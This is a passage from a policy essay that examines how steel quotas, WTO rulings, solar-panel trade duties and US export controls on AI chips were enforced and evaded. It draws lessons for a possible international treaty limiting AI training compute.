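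Unlike the cartel, the Commission could impose production quotas. Article 58 of EUR-Lex's *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* allowed it to do so in a "manifest crisis" if the Council, which represented the governments, agreed. The founding governments had signed the treaty in 1951, long before anyone knew whose mills the quotas would hurt. The Commission used this power on 31 October 1980. West Germany disliked the quotas and held out for better terms, but agreed in order to preserve European unity. Wagman's plan for AI has a similar structure, in that governments would agree in advance on warning signs that trigger a slowdown.

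The European Commission's *Commission Decision No 2795/80/ECSC* (1980) required steel companies to show the Commission's inspectors a standard set of production documents. The usual fine was 75 ECU (the euro's predecessor) for each tonne of ordinary steel over quota and 150 ECU for special steels, according to a European Court of Justice case. The inspectors caught even small excesses, such as in early 1981, when the German company Thyssen exceeded a quota of about 1.2 million tonnes by 3,851 tonnes, or 0.3%. The European Court of Justice records a fine of 288,825 ECU, or 75 ECU per tonne.

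The Commission fined 18 companies, 11 of them Italian, for overproduction in the first five quarters, according to a list the British government gave Parliament (Hansard, 1983). The fines totalled about 45.6 million ECU, of which the German company Klöckner owed 33.4 million. At 75 ECU a tonne, the total corresponds to about 600,000 tonnes, or roughly 0.4% of the steel the Community made in that period. Further cases were still open, and inspectors may have missed some false records. Even so, compliance was far better than under the cartel, where one country alone had exceeded its share by an eighth or more.

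Two things probably explain most of the difference. A company could challenge its fine in court, but it could not get the fine reduced by threatening to leave, and no government would give up its Community membership over steel. Extra steel was also hard to sell at a profit in the slump of the early 1980s, whereas German mills in late 1926 had full order books.

The quotas helped to shrink the industry, though how much is disputed. A British minister said in Hansard (1986) that they had largely succeeded in holding up prices while mills closed. The European Commission expected to have removed over 30 million tonnes of hot-rolling capacity by the end of 1985, but it still counted about 24 million tonnes of excess capacity (*Rules on aid and financial transfers to the steel industry after 1985*, 1985).

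Tarr argues that American capacity fell much further than the Community's, without quotas. But he measures the decline from 1974, and his figure for Community capacity that year must be wrong because it is lower than actual production. Between 1980, when the quotas began, and 1984, Community capacity fell by 15% and American capacity by 12%. Tarr's stronger objection is that quotas based on past production took work away from the cheapest producers and kept expensive mills open longer.

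The Commission also restricted subsidies. A code adopted in August 1981 allowed governments to support steel companies only as part of a restructuring plan, and required them to stop by the end of 1985. The code's own effect is unclear, since governments were short of money anyway. In the second half of the 1980s the Community dropped the quotas and other crisis measures and kept only its control of state aid, according to Sáez-García and Díaz-Morlán.

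Cutting capacity became harder again after the compulsory quotas expired in 1988. In the early 1990s the European Commission asked steelmakers to plan 19 million tonnes of closures, and European Voice (1995) reports that it gave up in 1994, when they had promised only 11 million. Some makers of steel beams kept coordinating after the quotas expired, and the Commission fined them for it in 1994. AI companies that wanted to slow down together would need governments to make clear which kinds of coordination were legal.

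### A licence, a promise and a failed subsidy treaty

A 1982 dispute between the United States and the Community shows how much difference enforcement can make. American steelmakers filed 132 complaints against foreign producers, most of them European, accusing them of selling steel that was subsidised or priced below fair value. Tarr reports that the US Department of Commerce found subsidies of 20% at British Steel and 26% at Italsider, but almost none at seven of the eight large German producers. Countervailing duties, which are extra tariffs on subsidised goods, would probably have shut the most heavily subsidised companies out of the American market.

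The Community settled in October by agreeing to limit its steel exports to the United States. For most products, American customs officers monitored the limit through export licences. German companies insisted on leaving pipes and tubes out of the main agreement. As part of the same deal, the companies that had committed to the main limit made only a non-binding promise on pipes and tubes, with no enforcement mechanism. They soon broke it as they competed for customers.

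Governments then tried to end the subsidies. Talks on a multilateral steel agreement began in 1989 and collapsed in March 1992. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, hosted a second attempt that started in 2001 and stalled in 2004. The United States wanted a ban with very few exceptions. Other governments wanted to keep subsidizing research, pollution control and plant closures, and developing countries wanted leeway to build up their own industries.

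Each of these exceptions had a reasonable purpose, but could also free money for other uses. A mill that gets a grant for new filters can spend its own money on a bigger furnace. An AI treaty that exempted safety research or military computing would face the same problem.

### China's capacity cuts and the Global Forum

In 2016 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, called for a Global Forum on Steel Excess Capacity. The forum had 33 members, including China, which makes about half the world's steel. Members exchanged figures on capacity and subsidies and reviewed each other's policies, but the forum could not punish anyone. In October 2019 China refused to extend the forum, saying it had already done more than its share.

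China announced in 2016 that it would close 100 to 150 million tonnes of steel capacity by 2020, and by the end of 2018 it said it had done so. The table compares that claim with China's later output and exports. The last two export figures come from the OECD's *International efforts to address the steel crisis are intensifying*, which gives the 2025 total and the increase since 2020.

| Year | Chinese steel output (million tonnes) | Chinese steel exports (million tonnes) |
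|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 808 | 108 |
| 2020 | 1,065 | 52 |
| 2025 | 961 | 131 |

China's steel output rose by almost a third in the four years when it was closing mills. This doesn't prove that the closures were fake. Some of the closed plants had already been idle, and China let companies replace old furnaces with new ones, which were often more productive. It also shut many small illegal furnaces whose steel had never appeared in the statistics, so recorded output rose when legal mills took over their customers. Still, capacity cuts were a poor measure of restraint. Similarly, a country could retire half its AI chips and increase its compute by buying faster ones.

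China's steel exports fell by half between 2016 and 2020 because Chinese builders were buying so much steel. The fall made the cuts look successful for a while, and China left the forum during this period. When construction slumped, the mills sold more steel abroad. SteelOrbis' *Global steel demand recovery to remain weak as excess capacity crisis deepens* puts Chinese demand for 2025 at 831 million tonnes, 130 million less than output, a gap almost exactly equal to the country's exports.

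### Excess capacity and trade duties in 2026

World steelmaking capacity reached a record 2,445 million tonnes in 2025, according to Eurometal's *Global steel excess capacity set to reach 745 million mt by 2028* (2026). The OECD estimates that capacity exceeded demand by 640 million tonnes in 2025 and expects the gap to reach 745 million by 2028. China accounts for just over half of this excess.

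The headline figure overstates the problem somewhat, because no industry runs at full capacity all year. If a healthy rate of use were 85%, about 370 million tonnes of capacity would be idle even in good times. Subtracting that leaves about 270 million tonnes of excess capacity in 2025, roughly twice what the European Union produces in a year.

Subsidies keep much of this capacity from closing. Relative to its assets, the median Chinese steel firm received 15 times as much support in 2024 as the median firm in OECD countries, and Chinese provinces and cities started 59 new support programmes in 2025. Many OECD governments also subsidise steel, and their companies compete with China's, so the OECD is not a neutral source. But its figures for Chinese exports are hard to dispute because importing countries record the same shipments.

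With no agreement to enforce, importing countries have turned to anti-dumping duties (extra tariffs on goods sold below fair value) and countervailing duties. By 2025, there were 395 such measures on steel that had begun since 2016. The average wait for a provisional duty also fell, from 200 days to 144 in 2025.

Exporters have found ways around many of these duties. The OECD examined more than 260 cases that followed investigations of Chinese steel in 2023 and 2024. OECD countries bought less of the targeted products from China, as intended. But in 88 cases, Chinese exports of the same product to Southeast Asia rose, and in 51 of those cases, Southeast Asian exports of the product to OECD countries then rose too. This does not prove that the same steel was passing through Southeast Asia, but coincidence is unlikely to explain so many cases.

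A company can also avoid a duty by changing the product slightly. There are about 3,500 grades of steel, and a duty on galvanised sheet does not apply to plain sheet that another country buys, coats with zinc and sells on. Tariffs on nearly all steel from nearly all countries leave fewer gaps, but they also hit producers who have done nothing wrong, and they cost the importing country a lot. Tarr and Morkre estimated in 1984 that an American import quota would cost consumers about $114,000 a year for each job it saved.

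The Global Forum has continued without China. Its 28 members buy almost 70% of the world's steel imports and are now working on a framework for joint action. If they all closed their markets at the same time, Chinese mills could not redirect their steel from one member to another. But this plan depends on every member giving up cheap steel, which some countries have welcomed.

### How the WTO got the United States to withdraw a tariff

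WTO rules limit when a government may raise tariffs, and a member harmed by a breach can bring a case to a panel of experts. The loser can appeal. Between 1995 and 2019, appeals went to the Appellate Body, a standing group of seven judges. Its rulings took effect unless all members, including the winner, voted against them. The WTO cannot fine anyone, but if the loser does not change its policy, the winner may raise tariffs on the loser's goods to match the harm.

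In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed emergency tariffs of up to 30% on many kinds of steel for three years. The European Union, Japan, China and five other members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) brought cases there. On 10 November 2003 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the tariffs were illegal, because the United States had not properly shown that a surge of imports was causing the industry's trouble.

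The European Union had already prepared a list of American goods worth about $2.2 billion a year on which it would raise tariffs in mid-December. The list included citrus fruit from Florida and textiles from the Carolinas, states that mattered for Bush's re-election. He withdrew the steel tariffs on 4 December, 24 days after the ruling.

Bush said the tariffs had achieved their purpose and the economy had improved. American manufacturers that used steel had also complained about higher prices. Both may have influenced him, but he had planned to keep the tariffs until 2005. The timing strongly suggests that the United States, though a superpower, complied with the ruling because other countries were about to impose a specific and legal penalty.

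The case is less encouraging if we count from when the tariffs began. They lasted more than 20 months, and the United States owed nothing for that period because WTO remedies apply only to the future. In that time, the 10,000 H100s from the earlier examples could perform about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 200 times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. A country that broke a training ban could finish its model and then comply with such a ruling.

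### Why WTO rulings now carry less weight

An appeal needs three Appellate Body judges. The United States complained for years that the judges exceeded their powers and took too long, and from 2017 it blocked every new appointment. The terms of two of the last three judges ended in December 2019, and the body has been unable to hear appeals since. A country that loses before a panel can still appeal, and because the body has no judges, the ruling never takes effect.

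The European Union, China, Japan and other WTO members have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration. The United States has not joined them.

The United States has also changed the legal basis of its steel tariffs. In 2018 President Trump imposed a 25% tariff under a 1962 law that lets presidents restrict imports that threaten national security. His defence secretary had written that the armed forces needed only about 3% of American steel output. WTO rules allow a government to take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in a war or other international emergency. The United States interprets this to mean that no WTO panel may overrule its judgment. In December 2022 panels rejected this reading and ruled against the tariffs in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey, finding no emergency of the required kind.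 The United States appealed to the empty Appellate Body and kept the tariffs.

This time the European Union put its own tariffs on American goods without waiting for a ruling. It imposed them in June 2018 and suspended them after a 2021 truce that let a fixed amount of European steel enter the United States duty-free. Trump ended that arrangement in 2025 and in June of that year doubled the steel tariff to 50% for most countries. The Supreme Court ruled against many of his other tariffs in February 2026, but the steel tariffs were not affected because they rest on a different law.

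The European Union fought the 2002 US tariffs in court, but like the United States it now relies on high steel barriers of its own. In 2018 it began charging a 25% tariff on steel imports above certain quotas, an emergency measure that WTO rules did not let it keep beyond June 2026. In October 2025 the Commission proposed a replacement that would cut the duty-free quotas by nearly half, to 18.3 million tonnes a year, and double the tariff above them to 50%.

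National security is a much easier argument to make for AI than for steel. A treaty on frontier AI with a similar exception would be close to voluntary if each government could decide when the exception applied.

### Where steel and AI differ

Steel is among the easiest industries to monitor. Blast furnaces are huge, hot and run for years, and customs officers weigh the steel at the border. The cartel's members knew within months who was overproducing, and anyone can see China's exports today. Most attempts to limit production and subsidies still failed, because nobody had both the power and the will to punish violators. Better inspection technology for AI would not solve that problem.

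Delay also does less lasting harm in steel than it might with AI. Excess production lowers prices for a while, but a mill that stays open this year can close next year. The American tariffs cost foreign steelmakers money during the 20 months they lasted, but the trade recovered. A dangerous AI model, however, may be impossible to withdraw once somebody has copied its weights.

Steel and AI also differ in who is harmed. A country that overproduces steel pays for the subsidies, but its foreign competitors suffer most of the damage, so it has little reason to stop until they force it to. A government that fears losing control of its own AI has a motive for restraint that no steel-producing country had, but a government that hopes for a decisive lead in AI has a far stronger motive to cheat than steel producers did.

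Steel companies often asked for limits because scarcity raised prices. The companies that resisted were usually the ones that could expand most cheaply, such as the German mills in 1926 and the small firms around Brescia in the 1970s. An AI developer that found a much more efficient way to train models would be in a similar position, because it would lose the most from a limit on compute and need the fewest chips to break it.

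## What happened when governments tried to restrict trade in solar panels?

The steel producers with the lowest costs had the most to lose from limits. Nearly all the lowest-cost solar producers are Chinese. The United States has used duties since 2012 to keep their products out, and in 2013 the European Union negotiated a minimum price with them. Both had customs officers, courts and long experience with trade law, but much of the production moved to places the rules did not cover.

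### How China came to dominate solar manufacturing

Making a solar panel takes five steps. Factories refine silicon into very pure polysilicon, form it into ingots and slice the ingots into thin wafers. They turn the wafers into cells, which generate electricity from light, and assemble the cells into panels. The industry measures output in gigawatts (GW), the power the finished panels could deliver in full sun.

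| Stage | China's share, 2024 or later |
|---|---|
| Polysilicon | about 90% |
| Wafers | 97% |
| Cells | about 90% |
| Panels | about 80% |

The polysilicon and panel figures come from the IEA, an intergovernmental energy agency, and the wafer figure comes from pv magazine's *Thirty-five countries now operate GW-scale annual PV markets* (2025). The cell figure comes from *Solar Manufacturing in Asia at a Crossroads* (Pitt, Movalia and Jain, 2026), which puts the shares for polysilicon and wafers even higher, at over 99%.

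Chinese solar companies grew in the 2000s by exporting to Europe, where governments paid generously for solar electricity. Chinese local governments helped them with land, loans and tax breaks. Between 2011 and 2022, China invested over $50 billion in solar factories, ten times as much as Europe, according to the South China Morning Post. Panels also became cheaper as production grew. Historically, each doubling of the total number ever made has cut the price by roughly 20%. At that rate, a tenfold increase, or about 3.3 doublings, cuts the price to about 48% of its earlier level.

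Then China's solar industry built too many factories. CSIS's *China’s Solar Industry Is in Upheaval* links the latest boom to China's 2020 pledge to cut carbon emissions, after which local governments competed to attract solar factories. Panel prices halved in 2023 and fell another 25% in 2024. China's factories can now make more than twice as many cells as the world needed in 2025.

### From China to Taiwan to Southeast Asia

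The first American duties followed a complaint led by SolarWorld, a German company with a factory in Oregon. In such cases the Commerce Department sets the rates, and the US International Trade Commission (USITC) decides whether imports have harmed American producers. In December 2012 the United States imposed anti-dumping and countervailing duties totalling 24% to 36% for most large Chinese exporters.

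The duties applied to cells made in China, but not to panels that Chinese factories assembled from foreign cells, so Chinese companies bought cells in Taiwan and kept assembling panels at home. The Commerce Department valued American imports of Chinese cells and panels at about $3.1 billion in 2011 and $1.5 billion in 2013, a drop partly due to falling prices. Imports from Taiwan were about $660 million in 2013. New duties in February 2015 covered both Taiwanese cells and the panels assembled in China.

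China had meanwhile put its own duties on American polysilicon. American producers lost most of their largest market, and a big plant in Washington state stopped production in 2019. A measure meant to protect another stage of American solar manufacturing thus helped to damage the country's polysilicon producers.

Chinese companies then built factories in Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and Cambodia. By 2022 those four countries supplied more than three-quarters of American panel imports, according to Pitt and colleagues.

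In 2018 the United States added a tariff on solar panels from most of the world, starting at 30%. For most of the period from 2019 to June 2024, it exempted two-sided panels, which also collect light from behind. These were a small part of the market when the exemption began, but by 2024 they made up almost everything that American producers sold, according to USITC's *Crystalline Silicon Photovoltaic Cells, Whether or Not Assembled Into Modules* (2025). They had become a better product anyway, but the exemption gave importers another reason to switch.

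### The circumvention finding and the two-year waiver

In February 2022 Auxin Solar, a small Californian manufacturer, complained that the Southeast Asian factories were doing little more than finishing Chinese products. The Commerce Department began to investigate whether this circumvented US duties on Chinese products. Importers risked having to pay duties on panels they had already bought, and many postponed orders and building projects.

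That June, before the department had reached a preliminary finding, President Joe Biden issued a two-year waiver of any duties that might result from the case. In August 2023 the department found that five of the eight companies it had examined were circumventing the 2012 duties, but the waiver remained in place until June 2024. Imports from Vietnam, Thailand and Malaysia rose from 38.9 GW in 2023 to 49.0 GW in 2024, according to USITC figures. In August 2025, more than a year after the waiver ended, a trade court ruled that it had been unlawful.

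Companies could also avoid the finding by changing suppliers. A factory in the four countries could use wafers from outside China, or keep using Chinese wafers if it bought at least four of six other listed components, such as glass and aluminium frames, from elsewhere. So a company could comply fully and still depend on China for wafer production, the stage that China dominates most.

### The 2025 duties and the move to Indonesia and Laos

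American manufacturers filed a new case against the four countries in April 2024. The United States imposed provisional duties that autumn and final duties of up to 3,400% in June 2025. The table shows USITC figures for combined American imports of cells and panels, in GW.

| Source | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 15.8 | 20.9 | 3.7 |
| Thailand | 11.4 | 15.9 | 6.2 |
| Malaysia | 11.8 | 12.2 | 5.8 |
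| Indonesia | 0.6 | 2.0 | 19.8 |
| Laos | almost 0 | 2.0 | 9.9 |
| India | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Ethiopia | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| All countries | 59.6 | 70.1 | 55.0 |

Between 2024 and 2025, imports from Vietnam, Thailand and Malaysia fell by 33.3 GW. Imports from Indonesia and Laos rose by 25.7 GW, which replaced about three-quarters of the loss.

The duties hurt the factories they targeted. Pitt and colleagues report that companies closed or cancelled 29 GW of existing and planned panel capacity in the four countries, a reduction of nearly 40%. By early 2026 new investment there had almost stopped, but Chinese companies were already investing in Indonesia, Laos and other countries instead.

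American manufacturers also reacted quickly, filing a case against India, Indonesia and Laos on 17 July 2025, 23 days after the previous duties became final. The Commerce Department announced preliminary duties in February 2026. The final combined rates are 249% for India, up to 268% for Indonesia and up to 219% for Laos (Ojha 2026, *US finalises AD/CVD duties on solar cell imports*). On 14 October, the USITC found that the imports had harmed American producers (DiGangi 2026, *Solar imports from India, Indonesia, Laos injured US manufacturers*). The department ordered the duties in November (Law360, *Commerce Orders India, Indonesia, Laos Solar Cell Duties*).

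Even this fast response may have been too slow to make moving unprofitable. Panels from Laos first reached the United States in December 2023, 26 months before the preliminary duties. Analysts quoted by Malaya (2025), a Philippine newspaper, said that Chinese-owned factories in Southeast Asia existed almost solely to avoid tariffs and sell to Americans at prices above the world level. To use invented figures, if a $200 million factory made 2 GW of panels a year and earned ten cents more per watt in America than it would elsewhere, the extra $200 million a year would pay for the factory in about 12 months. The owner could then abandon it when the duties arrived and still make a profit.

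By the first quarter of 2026 the Philippines supplied 24.8% of American panel imports and Ethiopia 9.2%, according to S&P Global. Several American manufacturers filed a circumvention case over Ethiopia in May. In the first half of the year Ethiopia and Kenya were both among the five largest foreign suppliers of cells, though total cell imports had fallen by 49% (PVTIME, *49%! US Solar‑Cell Imports Fall Sharply in H1 2026*). The manufacturers' lawyer, Tim Brightbill, promised to pursue offenders "wherever they move next" (Reuters, *US Commerce Department finalizes steep duties on solar imports*, 2026). They have fewer places left to move to, because by March 2026 more than 92% of the world's panel-making capacity faced some American restriction, according to the trade publication PV Tech.

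Duties this broad also hit companies that had nothing to do with the original offence. India was the most promising alternative to China, and Indian companies account for more than 95% of the investment in its solar factories since 2018. In the third quarter of 2025, India sent 99% of its panel exports to the United States. Two quarters later, its total exports had fallen by 80%. The suspicion had some basis, since Indian manufacturers rely heavily on Chinese wafers and polysilicon, but the duties hit a country that was building the independent industry the US government says it wants.

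### Europe's price agreement with Chinese exporters

The European Union tried negotiation. In June 2013 the European Commission imposed provisional anti-dumping duties of 11.8% on Chinese panels and announced that they would rise to an average of 47.6% in August. Germany and most other member governments opposed the duties, and China opened an investigation into European wine. Days before the increase, the Commission accepted an offer from Chinese exporters. Companies that joined would pay no duties if they charged at least a minimum price and kept their combined shipments below an annual cap. The Commission kept the exact terms confidential, but the press reported a minimum price of €0.56 per watt and a cap of 7 GW a year. About 90 companies joined at first.

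The monitoring was more thorough than in any of the American cases. A Chinese trade association shared out the permitted volume and issued a certificate for each shipment. European customs officers let panels in duty-free only if they came with a certificate and a special invoice showing the price. The companies also reported their sales to the Commission every quarter and had to let its officials inspect their books.

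An invoice may not show the whole deal. If the market price is €0.50 per watt and a customer buys 10 megawatts of panels at €0.56, the customer pays €600,000 more than the market price. The seller can return that money through a marketing payment or a discount on panels from a factory in another country. The agreement banned such arrangements, but an inspector had to find them in a separate contract.

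In June 2015 the Commission expelled ReneSola, ET Solar and Canadian Solar, which made most of its panels in China. Its reasons included undisclosed benefits to customers and sales of panels from other countries that made the real price impractical to monitor. All three companies then had to pay the duties. In February 2016 the Commission extended the duties to panels arriving through Taiwan and Malaysia, but exempted genuine manufacturers there.

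Other companies left the agreement without cheating. Trina Solar, one of the largest, withdrew in December 2015, and more followed in 2016. The agreement was becoming a burden because world prices were falling faster than the minimum price. With a minimum of €0.56 and the average final duty of 47.7%, a company was better off leaving and paying the duty once its own price fell below about €0.38, because 0.38 × 1.477 is about 0.56. The Commission adjusted the minimum from time to time, which changed that break-even point. A company with a factory in Thailand could leave much earlier, since it could supply Europe from there without paying the duty.

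The volume cap mattered even less. It was easy to obey because European demand had slumped after governments cut their subsidies, and imports stayed below the limit. By 2014 the whole Union was installing only about 7 GW of panels a year from all sources.

In 2017 the member governments were willing to extend the measures for only 18 months. That October the Commission replaced the exporters' agreement with a minimum price that it lowered every quarter. In September 2018 it let all the measures expire, concluding that cheaper panels would help the Union meet its renewable energy targets. By then SolarWorld, which had also led the complaint in Europe, had filed for insolvency twice. Solar installations in the Union roughly doubled in 2019.

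An AI treaty could copy one strength of the agreement. The Commission could remove a single violator's privileges without ending the arrangement for everyone else, and the law already set the penalty, so no government had to invent one during a dispute. This worked because exporters needed the European market. Expelling the United States or China from an AI agreement would be harder, although members could still bar an individual company from buying chips or selling its services.

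### Tracing silicon from Xinjiang

American officials also tried to control what goes into a panel. Since June 2022, a US law has barred imports of anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, a region in western China, unless the importer can show that no forced labour was involved. The United States accuses China of forcing Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people, to work there, which China denies. When the law took effect, Xinjiang made about 40% of the world's polysilicon, according to the IEA's *China currently dominates global solar PV supply chains*.

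In the first four months, customs officers detained more than 1,000 shipments of solar equipment. To get a shipment released, an importer typically had to trace the silicon back through every factory to the quartz mine. Nobody can trace the silicon by looking at the panel, and polysilicon is so pure that its origin is very hard to establish in a laboratory. Wafer makers also often melt silicon from several suppliers together.

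Inspectors therefore depend on paperwork, and each customer's papers can look correct even when the factory's totals don't add up. Suppose a wafer factory buys 600 tonnes of silicon from Xinjiang and 400 tonnes from elsewhere. It sells one customer wafers containing 400 tonnes of silicon, with documents for the 400 tonnes from elsewhere. Then it sells a second customer wafers containing another 300 tonnes and uses the same documents. Neither customer can see the problem, but an inspector with the factory's complete books would find it, because 700 tonnes of certified sales cannot come from 400 tonnes of purchases from outside Xinjiang. Nuclear inspectors use the same bookkeeping, but American customs officers have no right to enter a Chinese factory and ask for its books.

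A company could also obey the law without buying any less from Xinjiang. The United States imported 70 GW of cells and panels in 2024, equivalent to less than 9% of the 804 GW of wafers produced worldwide that year. Other regions produced more than enough silicon to cover that. Several large manufacturers set up one supply chain for American customers and used Xinjiang silicon in panels for everyone else. The law gave Americans some assurance about their own panels, but it is unclear whether it reduced forced labour.

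AI chips are much easier to trace than silicon because each can carry a serial number. AI models are more like silicon. A developer can train a new model partly on text that a banned model wrote. Once that text is mixed with billions of other documents, inspectors would struggle to show where it came from using the finished weights, so they would need the training records.

### China's attempts to limit its own production

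The price collapse hurt Chinese manufacturers more than foreign duties did, and they tried to stop it themselves. In December 2024 the industry association organised a pact in which more than 30 companies agreed to restrain output. The Chinese government backed this effort in mid-2025 with a campaign against self-defeating price wars.

Attempts at restraint had some effect. China's polysilicon output fell in 2025 for the first time in 12 years, and by the end of November the average price was 34% higher than a year before, according to PV Tech's *Chinese polysilicon production has recorded its first decline in 12 years*. But exports from later stages of production still grew. In the first ten months of the year, China's exports of cells rose by 91% and its exports of finished panels by only 6%, as one would expect if more companies were assembling Chinese cells abroad.

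Some polysilicon producers also planned to jointly buy and close surplus factories. In January 2026 China's competition regulator warned them not to fix prices or divide up production, although another part of the government had been urging the industry to cut back. In April China ended the tax rebates on exports of wafers, cells and panels, according to IEA-PVPS, an international research programme on solar power. Unlike a voluntary pact, this changed what each company earned on every export sale.

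The industry was still in trouble by the summer. TaiyangNews' *China Solar PV News Snippets* reported that TCL Solar, a large manufacturer, expected to lose at least 3.6 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, amid continued oversupply. Local governments want to protect jobs and tax revenue, so they have reason to keep weak companies in business even when Beijing wants fewer of them. The same could happen with AI if a national government agreed to a limit while its provinces kept subsidising data centres.

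### Compliance did not mean success

A rule can change behaviour without achieving anything its authors wanted. The next table separates the two.

| Measure | Did companies obey? | Did it change where production took place? | Did it achieve its purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US duties since 2012 | Mostly, though some circumvented them | Yes for cells and panels, hardly at all for wafers | Only in part |
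| EU price agreement, 2013–17 | Mostly, but some broke it and others left | Somewhat, towards other Asian countries | No, European manufacturers kept failing |
| US ban on Xinjiang inputs | Probably in most cases, but hard to check | Yes for silicon in American panels | Unclear |

The American duties were supposed to revive American manufacturing. A decade after they began, the country was making none of the silicon cells they protected, and commercial production resumed only in late 2024. Panel assembly did far better, and in 2025 American factories made panels equal to about 70% of what the country installed, according to SEIA's *Solar Market Insight Report Q2 2026* (2026). But most of that growth came after Congress approved large subsidies in 2022, and by June 2025 panel capacity had risen sevenfold, S&P Global reported. The duties probably helped by keeping cheaper panels out, but they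 had been in force for ten years without producing such a boom.

American panel factories also still import most of their cells, because the United States can make only about 3 GW a year. In June 2026 a group of American manufacturers asked for a circumvention inquiry into Qcells, a South Korean company, because its Korean factories use Chinese wafers. Qcells had itself helped bring the cases against Southeast Asia.

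Washington was trying to control panel-making, the stage of production that is easiest to move. In 2024, panel factories outside China had enough capacity, in theory, to meet most of the demand there, according to IEA modelling reported by pv magazine Australia (2026). The bottleneck is wafer production, which China controls. For AI chips, the most concentrated steps are in countries allied with the United States, so a rule that controlled those steps would start from a much stronger position than the solar duties did.

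Supporters of the duties can also point out that moving production is expensive and that American imports fell by a fifth in 2025. If an AI agreement is meant to gain a year or two for safety research, a rule that everyone eventually gets around might still be worth having. But the solar companies replaced most of what they had lost in only about a year.

### Would users of cheap AI weaken enforcement too?

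Enforcement of the solar rules had opponents at home. SEIA, the American solar industry's association, represents importers and buyers of panels as well as manufacturers, and it opposed the duties. Far more Americans install panels than make them. Biden's waiver and the exemption for two-sided panels gave American buyers what they wanted, and the end of the European measures did the same for buyers in Europe. Governments could make these decisions in good faith, because cheap panels reduce carbon emissions, which was one of their official goals.

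Businesses that use AI would have a similar motive to resist any rule that made it more expensive or shut out a cheap foreign model. A ban on larger training runs would hurt them less than a tariff, because they could keep the models they already had. Chips that developers could no longer use for training might run those models instead, which would lower prices for a while. The businesses would lose only future improvements, and people tend to fight harder for a product they already depend on.

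That could change as soon as a country outside the agreement, or one secretly breaking it, released a better model, because companies would want it if their competitors were using it. Solar panels have to pass through a port, where customs officers can hold them for months, but anyone can download a model's weights in a few hours. People who use a dangerous AI system do share its risks, though, whereas people who buy a cheap panel aren't harmed when a factory goes bankrupt. That might lead AI users to support enforcement if they take the danger seriously, but when the benefit is immediate and the danger is disputed, many will probably choose the cheaper product.

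## How well have export controls on AI chips been enforced?

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep American-designed AI chips from reaching China through export controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls, which are the closest test so far of whether governments can control AI's inputs. But China never agreed to the controls, so BIS has to enforce them without the help that a treaty partner would owe.

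### Four years of changing rules

The first rule, of 7 October 2022, required a licence to sell chips to China if they combined fast calculation with fast connections to other chips. This blocked Nvidia's A100 and H100, so Nvidia launched compliant versions, the A800 and H800 (covered in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, 2026). They calculated as fast as the originals but exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* criticises BIS for relying so much on connection speed and for underestimating what developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips.

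A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test of connection speed and limited a chip's total processing performance and its performance per square millimetre of silicon. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's rated speed. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China still imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equal in computing power to about 220,000 H100s.

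| Date | Change in the American rules | Effect on sales |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips such as the A100 and H100 | Tighter |
| October 2023 | New limits that also cover the A800 and H800 | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for worldwide licensing | Tighter on paper |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
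| July 2025 | End of the H20 restrictions | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for chips such as the H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Limits on remote access, licences for five more countries | Tighter |

Washington loosened the rules mostly for commercial and diplomatic reasons. Chip companies and allied governments had protested against the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In November 2025, during a trade truce with China, BIS suspended for one year a rule that extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it (Federal Register, 2025).

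Until January 2026, US officials refused licences to export Nvidia's H200 chip to China by default. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. One condition, published in the Federal Register, caps shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the number shipped to American customers. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100, so for every million H200s sold in the United States, China could legally receive the equivalent of 500,000 H100s. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that such sales would help China build better frontier models. Sales may be small, though, since Nvidia's forecast for the current quarter assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue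 $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

### Renting chips instead of importing them

A Chinese company can use AI chips without importing them by renting them in Malaysia. For nearly twenty years American regulators have not treated cloud computing as an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The House of Representatives voted in January 2026 to change this, but the Senate must also pass the bill. In May the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance that companies with Chinese headquarters need a licence to get controlled chips anywhere in the world, but the guidance did not stop them from renting someone else's chips.

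The rule of 19 November 2026 addresses the renting of compute by controlling chip exports. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is a total processing performance of 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At 40% of their rated speed, these chips would take 38 days to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty, and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

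That threshold is strict for one site, but it applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres, so it does not directly limit how much compute one customer rents in total. Data centres that already provide more than the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because somebody might send them on to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. This spares the biggest cloud operators a lot of paperwork and lets BIS concentrate on less familiar buyers.

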